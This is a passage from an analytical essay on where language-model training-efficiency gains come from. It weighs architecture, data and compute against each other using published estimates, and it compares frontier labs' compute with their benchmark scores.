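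DeepSeek-V4, from April 2026, combines several of these ideas. Some of its layers merge neighbouring cache entries and attend only to a selection of them. Others compress the cache much further and attend to everything that remains. The table shows DeepSeek's estimates of the computing resources V4 needs to produce one token after a million tokens of text, relative to its previous model, V3.2, which already used sparse attention.

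| Model | Parameters used per token | Computation per token | Cache size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not given | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |

These savings apply to very long texts and would be smaller for short ones. DeepSeek redesigned the architecture mainly to make long chains of thought more efficient, so an architectural change can also make reasoning training more valuable.

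DeepSeek's V4-Pro had new attention, mHC and a new training algorithm, but these three major upgrades weren't enough to catch up with labs that had more compute. Epoch AI gives V4-Pro an ECI score of 149.2, a level OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed eight and a half months earlier. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.0 four days before V4-Pro came out. V4-Pro improved on V3.2 by 2.8 points in nearly five months, while the frontier's usual pace would have added 5.5. The ECI doesn't measure how cheap a model is to run, so it doesn't reflect much of what DeepSeek was trying to achieve.

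DeepSeek published mHC before releasing V4, and its reports describe the attention designs in enough detail for others to rebuild them. Mixture of experts is older, and Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have all used it. Closed labs may have better unpublished designs, which these tests can't measure.

### Can a conventional design reach the frontier?

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, comes close to a natural experiment on this question. Meta deliberately gave it a conventional architecture. It had no mixture of experts, so every token used all 405 billion parameters, and its main components matched those of Zhao's baseline. It did include SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two changes to the original transformer that had succeeded in the 2021 test. Meta trained it with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

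Meta's model scored 129.0 on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose design is secret, came out 71 days earlier and scored 128.8. The leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130.0. Meta came within about a point of both models without whatever architectural secrets OpenAI and Anthropic had.

OpenAI's secrets may still have been valuable. It may have used a better design to match Llama with less compute, or to make GPT-4o cheaper to run, and neither would show up in the score. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4o's training compute can't show whether OpenAI used less, because the estimate is based on the model's benchmark scores. The 90% ranges for Llama and GPT-4o are also about six points wide, which was a year of progress at the time. Llama's score is good evidence against a huge architectural advantage in capability, but not against a modest one.

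DeepSeek-V3 shows how much compute a lab can save with better methods. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored 133.1 with about a twelfth of the training compute. Architecture probably accounts for part of that difference, since V3 had latent attention and a mixture of experts. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change, because DeepSeek also used different data, trained the model to predict several tokens at once, did much of the arithmetic at lower precision and fine-tuned the model on output from an early version of R1.

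## Where have the gains in training efficiency come from?

Most of the gain in training efficiency since 2012 seems to come from better training data and from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grew as training runs got larger. Small changes to the transformer explain little of the gain.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues estimated that better pretraining methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But researchers who test changes one at a time usually find that each one reduces the compute needed by less than half. A 22,000-fold gain would require about 25 separate 1.5-fold improvements whose effects don't overlap. Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. His best guess of tenfold progress a year implies a million-fold difference in efficiency,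 yet the two designs are not that different.

### How do researchers estimate yearly progress?

Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and error on standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more useful every year:

L = A/(N e^(at))^α + B/(D e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates of progress. If a is 0.5, a network built two years later performs like one e^(0.5 × 2) = 2.7 times as large. By the 6ND rule, effective compute at constant spending grows by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. In the best fit, it doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

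The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending this rate over nine years. No comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The physical compute used for language models grew about a million-fold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth.

Later estimates, which mostly use benchmark scores, vary widely. Epoch AI lists three from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) alone: 6× a year from its main statistical model, 20× from a simpler one and about 10× from direct comparisons between models. Individual comparisons ranged from 2× to 400×. The highest estimate is in the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, though one commenter considers it too high.

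Comparing two models released close together can badly overstate the rate of progress in training efficiency. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. A comparison over a longer period gives a more believable result. OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, as it had for GPT-3 five years earlier. Epoch AI calculates progress of 2× to 5× a year from the difference in their scores on the MMLU exam.

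### Could the estimates be badly biased?

The fitted equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods in a given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Parker Whitfill (2025) objects that some labs have better methods than others, and that labs choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

Differences in how much data labs use can bias estimates of progress if they are related to the quality of the labs' methods. If labs with better methods use less data because they can compete without it, the largest datasets belong to labs with worse methods, and extra data looks less useful than it is. The fit then attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overestimates progress. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the fit underestimates it. In Whitfill's simulations,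 true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

Some evidence supports the first case. β, the exponent on data, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill suggests, as a first estimate, that Ho and colleagues' rate is about nine times too high.

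Applied to the whole trend, this correction would mean that the compute needed halved every six years instead of every eight months. Because the rate is an exponent, the total gain would fall from 22,000-fold to threefold. But the analysis covers only the data term of the equation, and Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

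### What do the small changes add up to?

Experiments avoid this bias because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets. In a paper released in November 2025 and later revised, Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
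|---|---|
| Normalizing before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting parameters with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward part | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of the older LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

Together, the changes helped even less than their separate gains would suggest. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

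Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference with an analogy. A Ford Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Comparing old and new engines only in a modern car therefore exaggerates how much engines have improved. Similarly, an old component does unusually badly in a transformer whose other components are modern.

Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took rough estimates from other papers: 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9-fold gain, these give a combined gain of about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

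### Which change altered the slope?

The missing gain could come from improvements that are worth more in larger training runs. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each family:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A larger α makes the slope steeper, so each increase in compute removes more of the remaining loss.

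| Design | α | Cut in removable error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |

The two transformers have nearly the same slope, so the newer components save a similar proportion of compute at every scale tested. The LSTM's slope is much shallower. To match a modern transformer that uses compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows as C^0.39, more than doubling with every tenfold increase in compute.

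A second improvement also depends on scale but doesn't change the model's design. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data. The rule put too much compute into network size, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens under the old rule, and one with about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens under the corrected rule. The correction saves little compute in runs of around 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training 3.7 times as efficient at this larger budget.

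Gundlach and colleagues used their curves to estimate the total efficiency gain over an LSTM when training with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much. Because the gains multiply, the table gives their shares of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
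| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The factor of 2.6 comes mainly from mixture of experts, estimated at 2, and the modern transformer's other components, measured at 1.33. Those other components are the kind of small change that researchers publish most often, and they account for less than 4% of the total efficiency gain.

Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap at 6.5-fold, comparing their total of 3,360-fold with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold. But their total covers 11 years, while Ho and colleagues' covers nine. At Ho and colleagues' rate of one halving every eight months, the gain over 11 years would be about 93,000-fold, which makes the gap 28-fold.

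Mixture of experts might fill part of the gap. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers that estimate much more than a 2-fold gain. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain keeps growing with compute.

### Why does scaling look like a series of new ideas?

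Steven Byrnes (2026) explains the effect with an imaginary history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to transformers in 2018, and then nobody invents anything for seven years. Because training runs keep growing, efficiency measured against the LSTM still rises another tenfold over that period, or 39% a year.

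The measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the training efficiency of a series of ever-larger transformers with mixture of experts improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with transformers that lack mixture of experts, the gain stays at twofold as the models grow, so the yearly rate is zero.

One commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that Ho and colleagues' estimate has this problem, because their dataset includes models of many sizes from the same years. In principle, the fit can therefore separate the effect of scale from the effect of time. As the commenter concedes, separating them is difficult in practice because compute and publication date rose together. Benchmark-based estimates face the same difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether gains depend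 on scale.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The experiments were tiny. By the 6ND rule, training the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is around 65,000 times that. All the final experiments ran in three days on eight GPUs of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017.

A small error in the slopes produces a large error in the total gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's slopes 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version of their paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

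The LSTM's slope is the least reliable input. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's slope steeper and the transformer's advantage smaller. But the passages in these experiments were only 128 tokens long, and the experiments may understate the transformer's advantage if it is larger on longer texts.

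The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust than the estimate of the total gain. It held in every sensitivity test. The two changes' share was also similar in the first version, at 91% for 2025 compute levels, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech, which led the research.

### Did better data do most of the work?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Millidge writes that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but perform far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's dataset was larger and included vast amounts of synthetic (machine-generated) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Labs also spend heavily on data.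 Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge admits that the argument rests more on experience than on detailed evidence.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho agrees that data probably explains much of the progress, and considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case. DistilBERT, a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. But Ho isn't sure synthetic data and distillation explain enough of the progress, because some studies try to exclude models trained this way and still find very fast progress. Scale-dependent improvements can't explain everything, because models improved over the year before he wrote even though training compute hardly grew.

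Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran the kind of experiment that Millidge had proposed. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

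These gains also overlapped. Together, the 2025 recipe and data were about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe and data, a gain of 1.57× a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give a total of 44 times.

The balance could be different at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering helps it more than a large one. Forethought cites a paper which found that with enough compute, it is best not to filter. The choice of test also favours data work, since a dataset can be filtered to suit multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han note that many changes to the model were meant to make large training runs possible, by preventing crashes or saving memory. Such changes add little in a small run that would have worked without them.

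Evidence from somewhat larger runs suggests a smaller effect. In a 2024 study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, though the study reported a tenfold gain for its new dataset.

The data explanation and the scale explanation partly concern different measurements. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed set of texts. Adding exam questions to the training data improves those predictions only slightly, but it improves benchmark scores much more. The switch to transformers therefore better explains the 22,000-fold estimate, while data probably explains more of the recent fast progress on benchmarks.

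### How much is left for better algorithms?

Byrnes divides progress into five categories: the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long texts, optimizations for particular hardware, better data, and new abilities, such as reasoning, that don't fit a measure of efficiency. Excluding the transformer itself, he estimates that improvements to the core algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He bases this on gains of up to 3-fold from mixture of experts, 1.5-fold from the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2-fold from those they left out.

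Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with $73 of training, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better optimization and 8-fold better data. He guessed these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

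Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described faster progress in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes. He wrote that every frontier lab regularly finds ways to save compute. Most improve efficiency by about 1.2×, some by about 2× and a few by about 10×, and he guessed that together they come to about 4× a year. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, suspects double counting. If a lab buys more chips, finds that they spend more time idle and then fixes the problem, it may count the fix as an algorithmic gain, even though the fix only lets it use more of the compute it bought.

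The strongest objection from Byrnes's commenters is that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six changes, while the field has produced more than 40. The commenter's examples include DeepSeek's latent attention and Muon, a newer way of adjusting parameters that the commenter credits with a twofold gain alone. One of the paper's authors replied that it covers progress only up to 2023, so it excludes many of these changes. That answers the objection to the paper, but Byrnes's estimate runs to 2026 and allows only a factor of two for everything untested. Still, if the untested changes overlap as much as the tested ones did, their combined gain will be far below the product of their individual gains.

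As an example of a large gain, the same commenter cites Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a commonsense test with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the result. Either way, DeepMind had an advantage that two other teams still lacked two years later.

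Another commenter argues that the total should include reasoning training because it lets a smaller model match a larger one. This is true on benchmarks, and the roughly tenfold gain would equal all the improvement Byrnes allows for the core algorithm since 2018.

### How long a lead could small changes give?

The table uses the lead-time formula to show how long a lab's lead would last if it had all the improvements in one of these estimates and its rivals had none. The last column assumes that rivals' software doesn't improve, which is close to what Whitfill's correction would imply.

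| Improvements that one lab keeps secret | Gain | Lead if rivals grow 12.3× a year | Lead if rivals grow 4.1× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the two scale-dependent changes, to 2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.6 | 5 months | 8 months |
| Public training recipes, 2019 to 2025 (Patel and Han) | 3.7 | 6 months | 11 months |
| Core algorithm since 2018, without the transformer (Byrnes) | Under 10 | Under 11 months | Under 20 months |
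| Public datasets, 2019 to 2025 (Patel and Han) | 12 | 12 months | 21 months |

In most of these cases, even several years of small changes to the model would give a lab a lead of only months. If we use Byrnes's figure of 30%, a lab that kept only one year of these changes to itself would be one to two months ahead.

If the scale explanation is right, a lab with more compute also gains more from methods that everyone knows. When two labs use transformers, the one with ten times the compute has 19% less removable error, whereas with LSTMs the difference would be 14%. A lab with little compute may also overlook a scale-dependent improvement, because the gain can look unremarkable in small experiments.

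If most of the gains in training efficiency came from data, a lab would do better to work on its data than on its architecture. A lab can keep a dataset private even while it sells the model, though rivals can hire the same data suppliers.

Magic, a small company, reports a much larger gain from technique than these estimates suggest. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe, built up from many improvements, that is more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight models. The recipe matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. But Magic compared its recipe only with open-weight models, and the frontier labs may have made many of the same improvements without publishing them.

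## Do labs differ more in compute or in technique?

Developers across the whole field differ mainly in how much compute they use, but this is much less clear among the frontier labs. Several models have matched or beaten rivals that took ten or even a hundred times as much compute to train. In the most detailed study of the question, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but that figure depends heavily on which models the study compared and how it counted compute.

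### How can researchers separate compute from technique?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute with the 6ND rule and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. After correcting the scores for lucky guesses, they fitted this equation:

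ln(y_i / (1 − y_i)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

- y_i is model i's score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, −0.84 for 30.2% and 1.70 for 84.6%. Log-odds suit exam scores because each extra point becomes harder to gain near 100%.
- β₀ is a constant.
- β log₁₀(C_i) is the contribution of training compute, C_i. The fitted slope, β, is 0.789, so ten times the compute would lift a score of 50% to 69%.
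- δ_t is shared progress: how much better models from period t do than models from the earliest period with the same compute. There are three periods, each lasting nine months to a year.
- ν_j is the developer effect, or "secret sauce": how much better or worse developer j's models do than their compute and release date predict.
- ε_i is whatever remains, and is specific to one model.

A developer effect is easier to interpret as a compute factor, M. This is the factor by which a developer without the effect would have to multiply its compute to get the same result. Multiplying compute by M adds β log₁₀(M) to the log-odds. Setting this equal to the developer effect gives:

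M = 10^(ν/β)

DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, so its factor is 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3. The effect of shared progress is 0.692 for the last period, which began in July 2024. The same formula converts that to a factor of 7.5 over the earliest period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found.

### How large are the developer effects?

The table shows the effects for the ten major developers. The 95% ranges are calculated from the standard errors, with the slope held fixed at 0.789.

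| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | About 60 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | About 60 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
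| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

All the factors compare a company with a group of small developers, not with its main rivals. The best estimate for OpenAI is about 10, meaning it needed about a tenth as much compute as a small developer for the same score. But the range runs from five times as much compute to 1/550 as much, so the study can't show whether OpenAI had an edge over small developers.

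The range is wide because OpenAI's models in the data are nearly all very large. If the true slope is a little below 0.789, compute explains less of their high scores and OpenAI's technique explains more. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are uncertain for the same reason, but their best estimates are close to OpenAI's. OpenAI's factor is only 1.2 times Anthropic's, and by the lead-time formula a secret advantage of that size gives a lead of less than a month.

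The effects are clearest for Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which has ever led the ECI. Their ranges are probably too narrow, because Mertens and colleagues grouped errors by developer, which understates the uncertainty about any single developer. Both companies specialised in small, efficient models. Epoch AI estimates that training Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, took 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Phi-4 scored 131.0 on the ECI, two points more than Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 40 times as much compute to train.

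Mertens and colleagues include better datasets, better engineering and the use of "teacher" models in the developer effect, as well as clever methods. A developer uses a teacher model's outputs to train a smaller model. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written. Nvidia made one of its most efficient models, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and then training the result to imitate the original. The 6ND rule counts only the compute for the small model, so the benefit of the teacher's compute is counted as part of the developer effect.

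Models from the same company also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the spread was 186-fold. Some of this comes from specialised models that do badly on a general exam, and some from errors in the compute estimates. But even a spread half as large would matter far more than the small difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's averages, so a company's average efficiency is a poor guide to how good its next model will be.

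### Where does the 80% to 90% figure come from?

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to break down the rise in the best score in their data, from Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They also used it to break down the fall in the compute a major developer needed to score at least 15%. The table shows each factor's contribution in log-odds.

| | Best score: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
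|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By this calculation, the 5,000-fold increase in compute explains more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The model-specific term of −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected for an OpenAI model of its size. Technique mattered far more for small models. Minitron 4B used a fiftieth of the compute of Google's Flan-UL2 and did slightly better, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally.

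The percentages come from a separate calculation, which splits up each model's performance instead of the change between two models. It attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares depend on the starting point, because log-odds have no natural zero. Counting compute from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a 20-millionth of what GPT-4 used, reproduces both percentages.

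The shares therefore mostly explain why a frontier model beats a tiny one, not why one frontier lab beats another. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), the university's summary of the study, attributes 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to scale without making this distinction.

Another calculation in the study measures how much of the variation in scores each factor explains, which bears more directly on how developers differ. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation and developer effects 18%. Across the 122 models from the ten major developers, compute explained 45% and developer effects 14%. Most of the rest was specific to individual models.

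Compute explains so much partly because it varies so much in this data. A model at the 95th percentile took 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th. The gap between frontier labs is usually smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out three days apart, differ about 12-fold in compute.

### Does compute still dominate in a fairer comparison?

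Llama 2 70B is a poor starting point for measuring progress at the frontier. GPT-4 came out four months earlier and scores 12.6 points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI used 18 times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, not 5,000 times. With a slope of 0.789, an 18-fold increase adds 1.0 to the log-odds, while shared progress over the same period adds 0.7, so compute still contributes more, but by a much smaller margin.

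The slope may be too steep for large models. It fell to 0.467 when Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models. That slope would cut compute's contribution to the difference between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 from 2.9 to 1.7. It would also make any developer effect correspond to a larger increase in compute. OpenAI's effect of 0.805 would equal a 53-fold increase instead of a 10-fold one.

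#### How much compute did the models really use?

Several of the compute figures are guesses. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size or training data, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for GPT-4.5 and 15 other models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶. With the lower figure, compute contributes 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the model-specific term changes from −1.3 to −0.5.

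GPT-4.5 may therefore look inefficient mostly because the estimate of its compute is wrong. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing GPT-4.5 with Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so they show what extra compute does when technique hardly changes. If OpenAI used ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the Llama trend predicts.

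Mertens and colleagues knew about the problem and repeated their analysis without the 16 guesses. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 73.2%. They again found that compute contributed most, at +1.5. However, the table for this check contains a mistake. It gives a total change of +2.5, but its parts add up to +1.2, and the two scores imply about +1.8.

A bigger problem is that they seem to have counted all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters when estimating its compute, though the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Their figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches that count. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, counts only the parameters in use, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a nineteenth as much.

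On that count, DeepSeek used only four times as much compute for V3 as Meta used for Llama 2 70B. A fourfold increase adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, just over a quarter of the actual change of 1.8. Most of the improvement would then come from technique, including the mixture-of-experts design. This is a rough correction, because refitting the equation with corrected compute for every model would also change the slope. But it means the check without guessed figures supports the headline result much less than it seems to.

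Counting all of a model's parameters could also explain why the equation shows a 7.8-fold gain from shared progress by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and then no further gain. If more of the later models were mixtures of experts, this method would have hidden real improvements in efficiency.

#### What about reasoning models?

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because training compute doesn't include the extra computation these models use to answer. When they added the models back, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

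Leaving them out also changes which model counts as the best. GPT-4.5 never led the ECI. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, it scores 137.6, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks before GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 came from OpenAI's largest known training run up to then, but it was worse than a model from a smaller run with reasoning training, the method that gave o1 its roughly tenfold gain.

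### When has a model with less compute done as well?

The table compares models whose rank by compute differs from their rank by score. The compute estimates are from Epoch AI's August 2026 data, and the scores are from its September data.

| Model | Company | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 146.9 |
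| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 139.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 149.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 130.5 |
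| DeepSeek-V3 (March version) | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 137.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 133.0 |

Epoch AI is 90% sure that an estimate labeled "confident" is within a factor of 3 of the true value, one labeled "likely" within a factor of 10, and one labeled "speculative" within a factor of 31. The table leaves out GPT-4o because Epoch AI estimated its compute from its benchmark scores.

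#### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5

The strongest case is DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version. It came out a month after GPT-4.5 and scored within half a point of it, with less than a hundredth of the training compute. Even if both compute estimates were off by as much as their ranges allow, GPT-4.5 would still have used almost four times as much. Neither model writes out long reasoning before it answers. But DeepSeek had fine-tuned the original V3 on output from an early reasoning model, so reasoning training may explain some of the result, and distillation from OpenAI's models may also have helped.

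Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 by four points with about a twelfth of the compute. OpenAI may already have been worried about a smaller rival. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's previous model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

#### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI used more compute for Grok 4 than any other company in the table used for a model, yet Grok 4 never took first place. A month later, GPT-5 scored three points higher with about an eighth of the compute. (An earlier comparison put the figure at a fifth.) Both compute estimates are speculative. If their errors are independent, the ranges leave about a one in four chance that GPT-5 actually took more compute than Grok 4.

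xAI's compute still bought it a great deal. In December 2024 its best model, Grok-2, scored 130.8, about 12 points behind o1. Two months later it announced Grok 3, which took about 12 times as much compute and scored eight points higher. According to Epoch AI, it was the first model in the group's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. By July, Grok 4 was within a point of the leader. A newcomer with a huge amount of compute could thus catch up with the frontier in months, but couldn't move ahead of it.

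#### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5

DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute, but eight and a half months later. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, so the true ratio could be very different. DeepSeek also benefited from the field's progress in the meantime. If software improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a lab in April 2026 would have needed only a fifth of GPT-5's compute to match it, and a seventh is well within the margin of error of that figure. The case shows that a lab with less compute could reach the same level by waiting, but not that DeepSeek had better methods than OpenAI.

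#### Llama 4

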